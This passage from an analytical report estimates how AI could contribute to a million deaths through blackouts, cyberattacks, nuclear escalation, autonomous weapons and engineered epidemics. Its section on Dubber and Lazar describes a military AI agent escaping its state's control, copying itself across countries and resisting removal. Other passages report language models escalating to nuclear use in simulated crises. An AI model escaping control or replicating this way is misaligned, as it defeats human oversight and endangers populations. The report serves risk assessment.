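The storm was so severe that some of these people might have died even with the power on. But KUT (2021) reports that the same analysis found no spike in deaths in neighbouring states that had the storm without widespread outages. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* compared 1,174 nursing homes within Texas and found that residents of the 231 homes that lost power or water then died at a higher rate than residents of the others.

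In summer the danger is heat, which causes heatstroke and strains the heart. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) cites research that linked the August 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States to a 122% rise in accidental deaths and a 25% rise in other deaths.

Water supplies can fail too, because pumps and treatment plants need electricity. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, flooding cut off water and sanitation services for about half of residents, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*. Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, found that the risk of dying from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was 43% higher in the six months after the hurricane than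 a year earlier. Dirty water could be part of the reason, but so could untreated wounds and struggling hospitals.

Unsafe water can make a huge number of people ill while killing relatively few. During Yemen's civil war, damage to water and sewage systems contributed to a cholera epidemic with more than 2.5 million suspected cases and about 4,000 deaths. Most cholera patients survive if they get clean water and salts in time, but a much larger share would die in a long blackout that left them without both.

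Food usually takes longer to run out, but its supply also depends on power. Shops need refrigeration and working payment systems, and delivery trucks need fuel from electric pumps. *The Impact of Natural Disasters on Maternal Health* describes people in Puerto Rico waiting for hours in the heat for supplies. Mass starvation didn't follow there or in Texas, so real blackouts provide the weakest evidence for starvation, even though it is one of the few causes of death that could eventually threaten nearly everyone.

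### Why duration and extent matter more than the initial failure

Just after half past twelve on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal, home to about 55 million people, lost almost all their electricity. Grid operators restored power to much of the peninsula that evening, and by seven the next morning Spain's supply had recovered to 99% of demand. The two countries reported eight deaths, four of them from carbon monoxide or fires.

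Konstantinoudis and Riou estimate that the Iberian blackout caused 167 excess deaths in Spain by the end of the second day after it, with a range of 28 to 300. They found no clear excess in Portugal. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* gives almost the same figure for Spain, with 84 on the first day after the blackout and 83 on the second. But over the whole week, Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess in Spain either. Some very frail people may have died only a few days earlier than they would have without the blackout.

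Hurricane Maria affected far fewer people for far longer. Restoring power to most residents took more than 200 days, and after a month only 9 of Puerto Rico's 68 hospitals had power again. The first official report gave 64 deaths. A later government-commissioned study estimated 2,975, and other estimates range from about 3,000 to more than 4,500.

| Event | People in the area | Time without power | Early or official count | Excess deaths |
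|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 55 million | About 10 hours | 8 | 167 (Spain, three days) |
| Texas, 2021 | 29 million | Up to several days | 246 | 702 (one week) |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | 3.3 million | Months | 64 | 2,975 |

Spain and Portugal had about 17 times as many people as Puerto Rico but roughly one eighteenth of the excess deaths. Duration explains only part of the difference, because Maria also wrecked homes and caused flooding, while the Iberian blackout came in mild weather. But BuzzFeed News estimated that Maria caused 961 excess deaths in the first six weeks. If the total was about 2,975, roughly two thirds of the deaths came later, when the wind and flooding had long passed. That fraction is approximate because the two estimates use different methods.

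The length of an outage matters so much partly because stored supplies run out. The battery in a home oxygen machine lasts for hours, and a hospital generator may have fuel for a few days. Many households have enough food for about a week. A short blackout mostly kills people who had no reserve or who had an accident, but once reserves run out, healthy people are in danger too.

The size of the affected area matters because it determines whether anyone nearby can help. Some of Puerto Rico's dialysis centres brought in generators, medical supplies and water filters from the US mainland, and many residents left the island. If the mainland had lost power too, it would have had little equipment to spare and nowhere to take evacuees. But even a failure across a huge area isn't enough to cause mass deaths if it is brief. In July 2012 India's grid failed across a region of more than 600 million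 people, and operators restored most of the supply within about a day.

About 84 people a day died in Puerto Rico in the winter before Maria, so 961 extra deaths in six weeks mean the death rate rose by roughly a quarter. In the earlier example of a country of 100 million people, the same rise would have to last for about five years to kill a million. A blackout that killed a million within a few months would have to be much deadlier than the first weeks after Maria, or affect a much larger population.

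### When the same AI fails in many places

AI could accidentally cause a very widespread blackout through common-mode failure, in which many systems fail at once because they share a component. Suppose 20 electricity companies each have a 1% chance of a serious software failure in a given week. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 20 companies have one in the same week is effectively zero. If they all use the same AI model to balance supply and demand, and the same unusual conditions make it fail at every company, the chance could be close to 1%.

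A single fault in ordinary software can already disrupt many organizations at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that outages in late 2026 affected Microsoft platforms and several US government agencies, and that officials attributed most of them to technical problems rather than attacks. A fault in an AI model shared by many companies could plausibly cause similar disruption.

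An accident like this seems less likely to last for months, because engineers can switch the model off and return to older software or manual control. After the Spanish grid lost almost all its power, engineers restarted it in less than a day. The outage would last much longer only if the faulty model damaged equipment that takes months to replace, or if the companies couldn't run the grid without the model. That could happen if they had let go of the staff who knew how, or discarded the older software.

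In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre drew attention to the growing use of AI in critical national infrastructure, especially where security is inadequate. It was concerned with cyber threats, which are a different problem from a model making the same mistake everywhere. To estimate the risk of an accident, we would need to know how many utilities share a model and how long each could manage without it. Regular drills with the AI switched off would provide some of that information and could also preserve the skills needed to work without it.

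### Attackers with AI agents

Hackers have caused blackouts without AI. In December 2015 they cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. Workers restored it within hours, partly by going to substations and operating the equipment by hand. A year later, another attack cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. There are no reports of deaths from either attack.

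The 2015 attackers spent months preparing. AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, could do much of that work and let one group prepare attacks on many companies at once. AI might therefore increase a blackout's area more than its duration, which depends mostly on how quickly people can repair equipment or work around it.

Attackers are already using such agents for other purposes. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports on an assessment that the NCSC published on 24 November 2026. The agency had seen a clear increase since September in cyberattacks that used AI. The agents worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. But they exploited weaknesses that defenders already knew about, and the NCSC said good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. The agents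 were also easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later versions might not be.

Earlier that month the NCSC had considered it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. The agency also expects defenders to keep an advantage because they control the systems under attack, provided that they invest in using that advantage, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). AI capabilities are still improving quickly. On 1 December the agency reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. That result is good evidence about AI's ability to break into computer networks, but not about how long an attack would leave a city without electricity.

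In its own warning on 5 December, quoted by Skinner, the FBI said that hackers had run AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors around the world. (The FBI calls AI "SI", for "super intelligence", because of a presidential order, not because the hackers have superhuman systems.) The FBI also lists energy and healthcare among the sectors that hackers have attacked with ARTEX, an AI tool for finding and exploiting security weaknesses. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, and that the FBI names no victims and doesn't give the number of incidents.

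Neither the NCSC's assessment nor the FBI's warning, as these outlets report them, mentions a death or a power cut caused by the attacks. The FBI counts government and law enforcement as "critical infrastructure", so an attack on it might mean the theft of police records. A hacker who can read the staff's email at an electricity company may still have no way to control the grid. The warnings are strong evidence that attacks are becoming cheaper and more common, but we can't use them to estimate how many people such attacks might kill.

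### Dubber and Lazar's argument about military AI

A hostile state may want the damage itself, unlike criminals who want a ransom. The head of the NCSC has blamed hostile states for three quarters of cyberattacks on British infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) describe how a state could lose control of its own weapon. They argue that an armed robot that escapes human control can do only limited damage because it soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, while software needs neither and can copy itself.

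They argue that such software is feasible without superintelligence. In 2025 they found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous military cyber agent, but existing AI tools could perform most stages of an attack separately. The tools were weakest at deciding what to do after getting in. That gap has probably narrowed, since the tools in the FBI's warning can automate an attack from the first search for weaknesses to the theft of data, although people still direct them.

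Dubber and Lazar explain why states would build these agents and aim them at electricity, fuel and water. States could coerce an enemy by threatening its essential services. An agent could also retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed the government or cut it off from its own networks. This might appeal to small countries that can't afford nuclear weapons. Rivalry would push states to deploy agents before testing them properly. An agent could escape during development or, once deployed, behave in ways its operators didn't intend.

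In the last step, the state can't recall its weapon. The agent spreads copies and parts of itself across computers in many countries, and if defenders remove some, the rest can replace them. Dubber and Lazar accept that running a large AI model across scattered computers would be slow and difficult, but they expect well-funded states to manage it within a few years. They think removing every copy could require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

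They also reply to the objection that autonomous software would be too fragile, citing two much simpler programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, that spread around the world in 2017 and did more than $14 billion in damage. They argue that defenders might not notice such large files moving around, because thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from major companies without being detected in time. They doubt that a treaty would help much, because states can easily hide cyber weapons and leaked code spreads quickly.

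These replies make it plausible that a rogue agent could survive for a long time, but a blackout wouldn't necessarily last as long. If an electricity company disconnects its control systems and runs the grid by hand, as the Ukrainian companies partly did, the agent may still be spread across the internet but unable to keep the power off. Dubber and Lazar recommend manual controls, separate networks and backups that don't depend on computers, but warn that many operators lack these, largely because of the cost. The agent could attack again whenever a company reconnected its systems, so repeated outages are easier to explain than a single outage lasting months.

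A very wide outage would be difficult too. Dubber and Lazar point out that network traffic follows published rules, so software can interpret it easily. Power stations and water plants are less uniform, so an agent that had gained access to a hundred of them might still have to work out how to disrupt each one. Copies of the agent could work on many sites at once, which is an advantage over a human team, but nobody has demonstrated this at that scale.

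They don't estimate how long the power would be off or how many people would die. Their definition of a catastrophe also has no minimum number of deaths. One of their examples, near the lower end of the scale, is the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed roughly 230,000 people. An event could therefore fully support their argument and still kill far fewer than a million people.

In their account, the main difference AI makes is that nobody can call off the attack. States can already use human hackers against a power grid, but a government can order them to stop as part of a ceasefire. Such an order wouldn't stop an AI agent that had escaped the government's control.

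### Which links hold at a million deaths

| Link | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack can cause a blackout | Established | Ukraine, 2015 and 2016 |
| Blackouts kill more people than officials first count | Established | Texas, Spain and Puerto Rico |
| Very long outages can contribute to thousands of deaths | Established | Puerto Rico, where the storm itself also killed people |
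| AI makes it cheaper to break into computer networks | Established | NCSC and FBI warnings |
| AI lets attackers black out many regions at once | Plausible | Faster attacks, but no known AI-caused blackout |
| A shared AI model fails at many utilities at once | Plausible | Similar failures of ordinary software |
| AI keeps the power off for months across a very large population | Unsupported | No precedent, and no estimate from Dubber and Lazar |

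If the last link held, a million deaths would be quite possible. Based on the estimate of 2,975 deaths, Maria killed about one in every 1,100 people in Puerto Rico. The same proportion would be nearly 1.3 million people in India and about 300,000 in the United States. A million deaths in the United States would require a death rate a little over three times Maria's, which is plausible because, unlike Puerto Rico, the country would have no unaffected mainland to send help.

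A hurricane destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid, and crews had to rebuild it. An AI system would have to damage the grid as badly in a country at least a hundred times as populous, or prevent people from running equipment that still worked. Engineers could test this by estimating how much equipment an attack could damage, how many spares exist and how long replacements would take. We would learn more about the chance of a million deaths from those figures than from the number of cyberattacks.

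## War, nuclear escalation and autonomous weapons

A nuclear war could kill a million people within hours, so how it would cause mass deaths needs much less explanation than how a blackout would. But nuclear-armed states could have fought such a war without AI at any time since the 1950s, so a plausible account must explain how AI would make one more likely or more deadly.

### How many people a nuclear war could kill

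In 2022 a team led by climate scientists at Rutgers University modelled six possible nuclear wars. In each, the bombs set cities on fire, and the fires send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for years. Harvests then fail even in countries that took no part in the war. Three of the six wars show the range:

| War | Weapons | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
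|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the smallest war scenario, each weapon kills an average of 270,000 people, so four weapons on crowded cities would be enough to kill a million. The Hiroshima bomb had about the same yield and killed an estimated 70,000 to 140,000 people. At that rate, killing a million would take about 7 to 14 weapons. RAND's doubts about whether nuclear war could cause extinction therefore don't apply to a death toll of this size.

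A global catastrophe here means more than 800 million deaths. Even the largest war in the table would directly kill fewer than half that many people, so the rest would have to die of hunger, and the famine estimates are much less certain.

These estimates depend heavily on what people do after the war. The team assumed that countries stop trading food, that stored food runs out within the first year, and that half of the grain now fed to animals goes to people instead. They also assumed that each country feeds as many people as it can at a survival level and gives the rest nothing. In the model, ending the food trade without any war would leave about 5% of people, or roughly 350 million, without enough food. That is more people than in the smallest war scenario, partly because the calculation without a war doesn't divert any grain from animals to people.

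Under the most generous assumptions, there would be enough food for everyone even after the war with 500 weapons. People would have to eat all the crops now used as animal feed, waste nothing at home and share food equally across the world. The estimates leave out farmers switching to hardier crops, which would reduce deaths, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would increase them.

Critics doubt that so much soot would rise high enough. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a war with 100 weapons and found that most of the soot would stay low in the atmosphere, where rain would soon remove it. Scientists who expect a nuclear winter replied that the modelled city contained too little to burn. They also point to recent forest fires in Canada and Australia, whose smoke reached the upper atmosphere and stayed there for months. The dispute matters greatly for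 whether deaths could reach the billions in the last column of the table, but it hardly affects whether they would reach a million.

### Four routes from AI to a nuclear launch

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*). If the seven keep their word, none of them will build a machine that launches nuclear missiles by itself. But AI could still contribute in at least four ways to a war in which a person gives every order.

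A war could start if an early-warning system mistook something harmless for incoming missiles, officers passed on the alarm, and their leaders launched before the supposed attack arrived. The other side would then detect a real attack and respond. Such a false alarm occurred without AI in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more than five.

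Petrov's doubt was sensible, because real attacks are so rare that most alarms from even a very reliable system will be false. Suppose the chance of an attack is one in a million on any given day, and the system detects every attack but gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is only about 1%.

AI might make false alarms rarer by combining data from more sensors, but Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, expects it to make them more common. Garcia notes that machine-learning systems can behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training data. Developers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train these systems on, so they would have to rely on simulations and missile tests.

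Someone in Petrov's position could stop this route, but they have to be willing to doubt the machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. That is encouraging, though the comparison leaves out senior officers. The paper also warns that a military's own procedures could call for more trust in AI than its accuracy justifies. A well-trained officer could then pass on a false alarm by following those procedures.

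AI could also leave leaders less time to decide. If one army uses it to find targets and coordinate attacks faster, its rival has to speed up too or risk losing. Garcia argues that leaders could then feel compelled to approve a strike before they fully understand what is happening. She gives no example of this happening in a crisis. AI also doesn't make missiles fly faster, so one launched from Russia would still take about half an hour to reach the United States. Faster analysis could even give leaders more of that time to think.

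A leader's decision to wait would stop this route. Waiting is easier for a government with weapons that would survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines, because it could still retaliate afterward.

That ability to retaliate also deters a rival from attacking first, and AI could undermine it. Suppose a state builds an AI system that seems able to track its rival's submarines and mobile launchers. The rival fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack, so it puts them on higher alert, allows local commanders to fire them or, in a crisis, fires first. In an article published by the World Economic Forum (2018), Edward Geist, a nuclear security specialist at RAND, warned that AI might convince people they will lose if they hesitate.

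This can happen even if the tracking system doesn't work, as long as the rival believes it does. The rival's leaders could stop the sequence by hiding their weapons better instead of preparing to fire them sooner. The other state could offer to limit its tracking, but it would struggle to prove that it had deleted the software.

AI could also give advice that favours escalation. For example, a leader's staff might ask a language model for options, and it might recommend a nuclear threat. If the leader makes the threat, the opponent may respond with a bigger one. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that such models already advise human strategists. A leader can reject the advice, but may never hear about other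 options if all the ones presented came from the same model.

### What language models do in simulated crises

Researchers have tested the advice route much more than the other three. In an early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), language models ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. The experiment tested five models, all long since superseded. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, and two others used them in at most about 0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7%.

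In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then simultaneously chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war.

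At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, the kind that could destroy the other country. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing, and nuclear actions led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time. (The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses 95% for something milder. Both sides made nuclear threats or gestures in 95% of games, and the two figures happen to be the same.)

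GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it seem much more cautious than it turned out to be.

The rules explain some of the escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Payne also included random accidents, which could make a nuclear-level action more severe than the model had chosen but never less. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online critique, counts 46 of these accidents and attributes two of the three full-scale wars to them. In one of those two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning. In the other, it had chosen a campaign of nuclear strikes on military targets, which is short of full-scale war. Gemini started the third war deliberately, the only time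 a model chose full-scale war.

The 95% is also a share of games, and each game included many decisions. According to the same critique, even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or something worse in at most 11% of its actions. An average game lasted about 16 turns, and both players made a choice on each turn, so a game included about 32 choices. If each choice independently had a 10% chance of being nuclear, about 97% of games would include nuclear use.

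This helps to explain why Jensen and colleagues found a much lower rate. They gave eight models single multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios, 76 of them crises that might escalate, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crises, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and making nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. At a 2% rate, 32 independent choices would lead to nuclear use almost half the time. Neither calculation is a forecast, because choices in a real crisis wouldn't be independent and leaders wouldn't follow every recommendation.

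The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. The models recommended nuclear threats or strikes in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies, but policy can't explain the variation between identical runs. Because of that variation, two officers who asked the same question could get opposite advice.

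Nobody knows yet why the models escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that the training texts are the cause. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them, and their private doubts rarely appear in the training data.

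League and Dawson (2026) suspect in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the escalation comes from how the games are designed. In their own game, two nuclear-armed countries had a border dispute, and the AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list. The players found ways to avoid war, even after League and Dawson gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. When that side was then told to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players started using nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they can't tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results. They estimate that a few hundred runs with one model would settle this.

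If the goal is what matters, that is only partly reassuring, because a government that consults an AI system in a crisis will probably tell the system what the government wants to achieve.

Panda and Reddie object more broadly that games between AI models are evidence about the models and not about how people would behave in a crisis. That limits what we can learn from any of these experiments about the chance of war. A model's advice can lead to deaths only if it changes what a leader does, and none of the four teams measured that. Neither Payne nor Jensen's team had human players for comparison. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier game about a conflict between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but that game had no nuclear options.

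### Autonomous weapons and AI targeting

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Militaries in current wars more often use AI targeting, in which software suggests whom or what to attack and a person decides.

In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examine each target independently. If the officers were right, a person approved every strike but had little chance of noticing a mistake. The software would also have removed a limit on the bombing, since analysts identify targets much more slowly by hand. But commanders still decided how many civilians a strike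 could kill, and that policy could have caused many deaths however the targets were chosen.

In Ukraine, officials attribute most battlefield casualties to drones. A person steers most of the small ones over a video link, and on some, AI takes over for the final approach if jamming cuts the connection. So far, drones have therefore changed the war much more than autonomy has. The Delphi expert's estimate of the casualties added by AI-enhanced drones there (1,000 to 100,000, including the wounded) is too wide to show how much AI matters.

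To kill a million people directly, small drones would have to be available in enormous numbers:

deaths = drones launched × share that kill someone

If one drone in 20 killed a person, an attacker would need 20 million drones to kill a million people. Ukraine reported making about two million in 2024, so 20 million would take ten years at that rate. A larger industrial country could make them much faster. To launch them all within 100 days, the attacker would have to launch 200,000 a day.

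Supply would be harder than production. Small drones usually fly only 10 or 20 kilometres, so the attacker would have to bring them close to the victims, along with batteries, explosives and launch crews. The attacker would also have to find 10,000 new victims a day while people hid indoors and defenders jammed signals, shot down drones and bombed the factories. Runaway weapons would soon run out of supplies, as Dubber and Lazar argue, so killing a million people with drones would almost certainly require a government or an army to keep supplying them.

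Governments have killed on that scale with much simpler weapons. In Rwanda in 1994, killers with machetes and guns murdered at least half a million people in about 100 days. The organisers needed a very large number of people willing to kill. Autonomous weapons could remove that need, and with it the chance that soldiers refuse. This effect may deserve more attention than the weapons' speed or accuracy. Drivers, technicians and factory workers could still refuse, unless machines had replaced them too.

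Negotiators have made little progress on rules. Garcia reports that a United Nations expert group has met periodically since 2017 without producing a binding agreement, partly because states disagree about what counts as meaningful human control. More than 50 states have endorsed a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but they face no penalty for ignoring it.

Autonomous weapons might cause more deaths by starting a larger war than by killing people directly. If drones from two nuclear-armed states began shooting at each other over a disputed border, each government might have very little time to work out whether the other had ordered the attack.

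### How many of the deaths AI would add

If investigators found after a nuclear war that both sides had used AI to analyse intelligence, plan operations and draft options, that wouldn't show that AI caused the war. The same problem arises in the forecasters' dispute over "AI-related" catastrophes.

It is easier to compare probabilities before a war than to assign blame after one:

expected added deaths = (chance of war with AI × deaths with AI) − (chance without AI × deaths without AI)

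Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the chance of a nuclear war over 20 years from 5% to 6%, and that the war would kill 100 million people either way. The expected toll rises from 5 million to 6 million, so AI adds a million deaths on average, even though there is still a 94% chance of no war.

If the war did happen, AI's share of the responsibility would be (6 − 5) ÷ 6, or about 17%. Epidemiologists use a similar calculation to estimate what fraction of lung cancers in a population are caused by smoking, without knowing whether smoking caused a particular patient's cancer. The calculation is much less reliable for wars, because epidemiologists can compare millions of patients, while no war between two nuclear-armed states has ever become nuclear.

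AI might also prevent more wars than it caused, if it recognised false alarms more reliably or helped leaders understand an opponent's intentions. One proposal, from the online critique of Payne's games, is to give AI systems a role in nuclear treaties that would let them block an escalation but never start one.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence and warns that AI may affect all three. Because the terms multiply, if AI raised each by 10%, total risk would rise by about 33%. But the formula doesn't supply the actual numbers, and each route by which AI might raise risk needs its own evidence.

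Engineers could test the risk of false warnings by running AI systems on the sensor records of past false alarms and comparing the results with those of existing systems. Researchers could test how AI advice affects human decisions, which games between models can't measure, by giving the same simulated crisis to experienced officers and officials, letting a randomly chosen half consult an AI system, and counting how often each group escalates. The fear of losing the ability to retaliate is harder to test because it depends on what a rival government secretly believes.

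Researchers would then have to combine these results with an estimate of how often crises occur and how they develop. *The RAND Ontological Model for Assessing Nuclear Crisis Escalation Risk (ROMANCER)* (Geist, Goldfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype model of how nuclear crises escalate. Researchers could run such a model with and without the measured effects of AI and compare how often the crisis ends in nuclear war. The result would still depend on the assumed chance of war without AI, about which experts disagree widely.

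Conventional wars provide more data, but the effect of AI is hard to separate from other changes. Armies adopt AI while also changing their drones, tactics and commanders, so any of these changes could cause a rise in deaths. Researchers could compare similar units that received AI targeting at different times, if the armies released their records. They would also need to know what the units without AI targeting did instead, since an army that can't find a particular target may shell the whole neighbourhood.

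## Deliberately caused epidemics

Forecasters have linked a death toll to a mechanism more clearly for deliberate epidemics than for any other route from AI to mass deaths. Biosecurity researchers can describe the stages of such an attack without naming a pathogen or a technique, and some have estimated a probability for each stage. Experiments have also tested whether AI can help a beginner do the laboratory work, which is the most disputed stage.

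### How a small outbreak reaches millions

A contagious disease can keep spreading without further action by the attacker, because each patient can infect others. A drone attack, by contrast, needs a constant supply of drones, and a blackout usually stops killing people soon after the power returns. If every patient infects two people, a single case leads to about a million new cases in the twentieth round of infection (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). With five days between rounds, that takes a little over three months. The size of the initial attack makes little difference, because an outbreak that begins with ten patients reaches the same size only three or four rounds sooner.

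COVID-19 caused about 20 million excess deaths in three years, according to GovAI, and the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 killed more than 10 million people before air travel was common. There are therefore clear precedents for a contagious disease killing a million people, but no blackout has killed nearly that many.

If isolation, vaccines and caution reduce the average number of new infections per patient from two to 1.2, the twentieth round has 38 cases instead of a million. If the average falls below one, the outbreak dies out. In 2003 health workers stopped SARS after about 8,000 cases, largely by finding and isolating patients. Experts disagree about how often such measures would work. GovAI reports that some consider an outbreak very hard to contain once even a handful of people are infected, while others point out that governments have kept Ebola from spreading worldwide.

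Few other routes to mass deaths have this property. Malicious software also copies itself, but an extra copy kills nobody unless it disables something people need to live. One nuclear strike can provoke another, but people have to order each one. An epidemic continues even if the person who started it regrets it. It would also probably reach that person's own country, which gives most governments and armed groups a strong reason not to start one.

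### Why knowledge is only one stage

For an attack to kill a million people, somebody has to want to cause an epidemic, know how to do it, have the practical skill, obtain the materials and release the pathogen without being stopped. The disease then has to spread, and the public health response has to fail. AI can most obviously supply knowledge, but it might also teach practical skills or help with planning. If it became good enough at biology, it could also help discover more dangerous pathogens.

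Removing one barrier can raise the overall risk only so far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all would-be attackers could find the necessary knowledge without AI, and that 5% of those could do the laboratory work. Then 2.5% could do both. If AI gave all of them the knowledge and changed nothing else, the figure would double to 5%. If AI also raised success in the laboratory from 5% to 50%, the figure would be 50%, or 20 times the original. This is why researchers argue so much about practical skill.

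GovAI's model covers attacks by one person or a very small group. It multiplies estimates of how many people have a relevant education, how many of them could make a virus, how many would avoid being stopped, how many would try in a given year, and how likely a released virus is to kill at least 10,000 people. A sixth estimate gives the eventual death toll.

Intent is among the least certain of these. GovAI guesses that 0.3 in a million people with a doctorate in laboratory biology would try each year, with a range from 0.03 to 3. Bioterrorism has been very rare, and COVID-19 doesn't seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to Islamic State or al-Qaeda. Kaelber (2026) reports in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their country while asking its Claude models for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Those requests are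 worrying, but people also hide their location to use services that aren't available where they live, so we can't tell how many of these users meant to hurt anyone.

In the model, the chance of an epidemic caused by such an attacker is 0.15% a year. This would rise to about 1% if future AI could coach people through the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody added new safeguards. The number of people able to make a virus would rise elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, partly because GovAI assumes that trained biologists are more likely to try than people who could make a virus only with AI's help. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower figures, 0.1% rising to 0.6%. All of these estimates are very uncertain, and GovAI's range for the 1% figure is 0.15% to 13%.

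If an epidemic takes off, GovAI expects it to kill about 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. It bases this estimate on natural epidemics because no terrorist has ever caused an epidemic. Rare, enormous epidemics greatly raise the average. Most of the sources GovAI compares imply an average of between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but the averages fall to between 400,000 and 1.1 million when epidemics that kill over 100 million are excluded. A typical attack that starts an epidemic might therefore kill fewer than a million people. GovAI also estimates that a released virus has only a one-in-five chance of taking off, because even specialists can't reliably predict from laboratory work how well a virus will spread among people.

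### What the forecasters expected

In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a broader question, about any epidemic that people cause. The study's 46 experts came from places such as leading biology laboratories and biosecurity research groups. More than three quarters had a doctorate, and 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The experts and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then reconsidered it under 13 assumptions about what AI could do.

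The experts' median estimate of the risk was 0.3% a year. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match the best of several expert teams on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. The generalists' answers were similar. On these figures, the forecasters attributed four fifths of the 1.5% risk to AI. If the risk stayed constant, 0.3% a year would mean about a 3% chance over ten years, and 1.5% about 14%.

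OpenAI's o3 model had matched a group of top virologists on that test by April 2025, before the Institute published the study. Most of the forecasters had thought AI wouldn't pass the test until after 2030.

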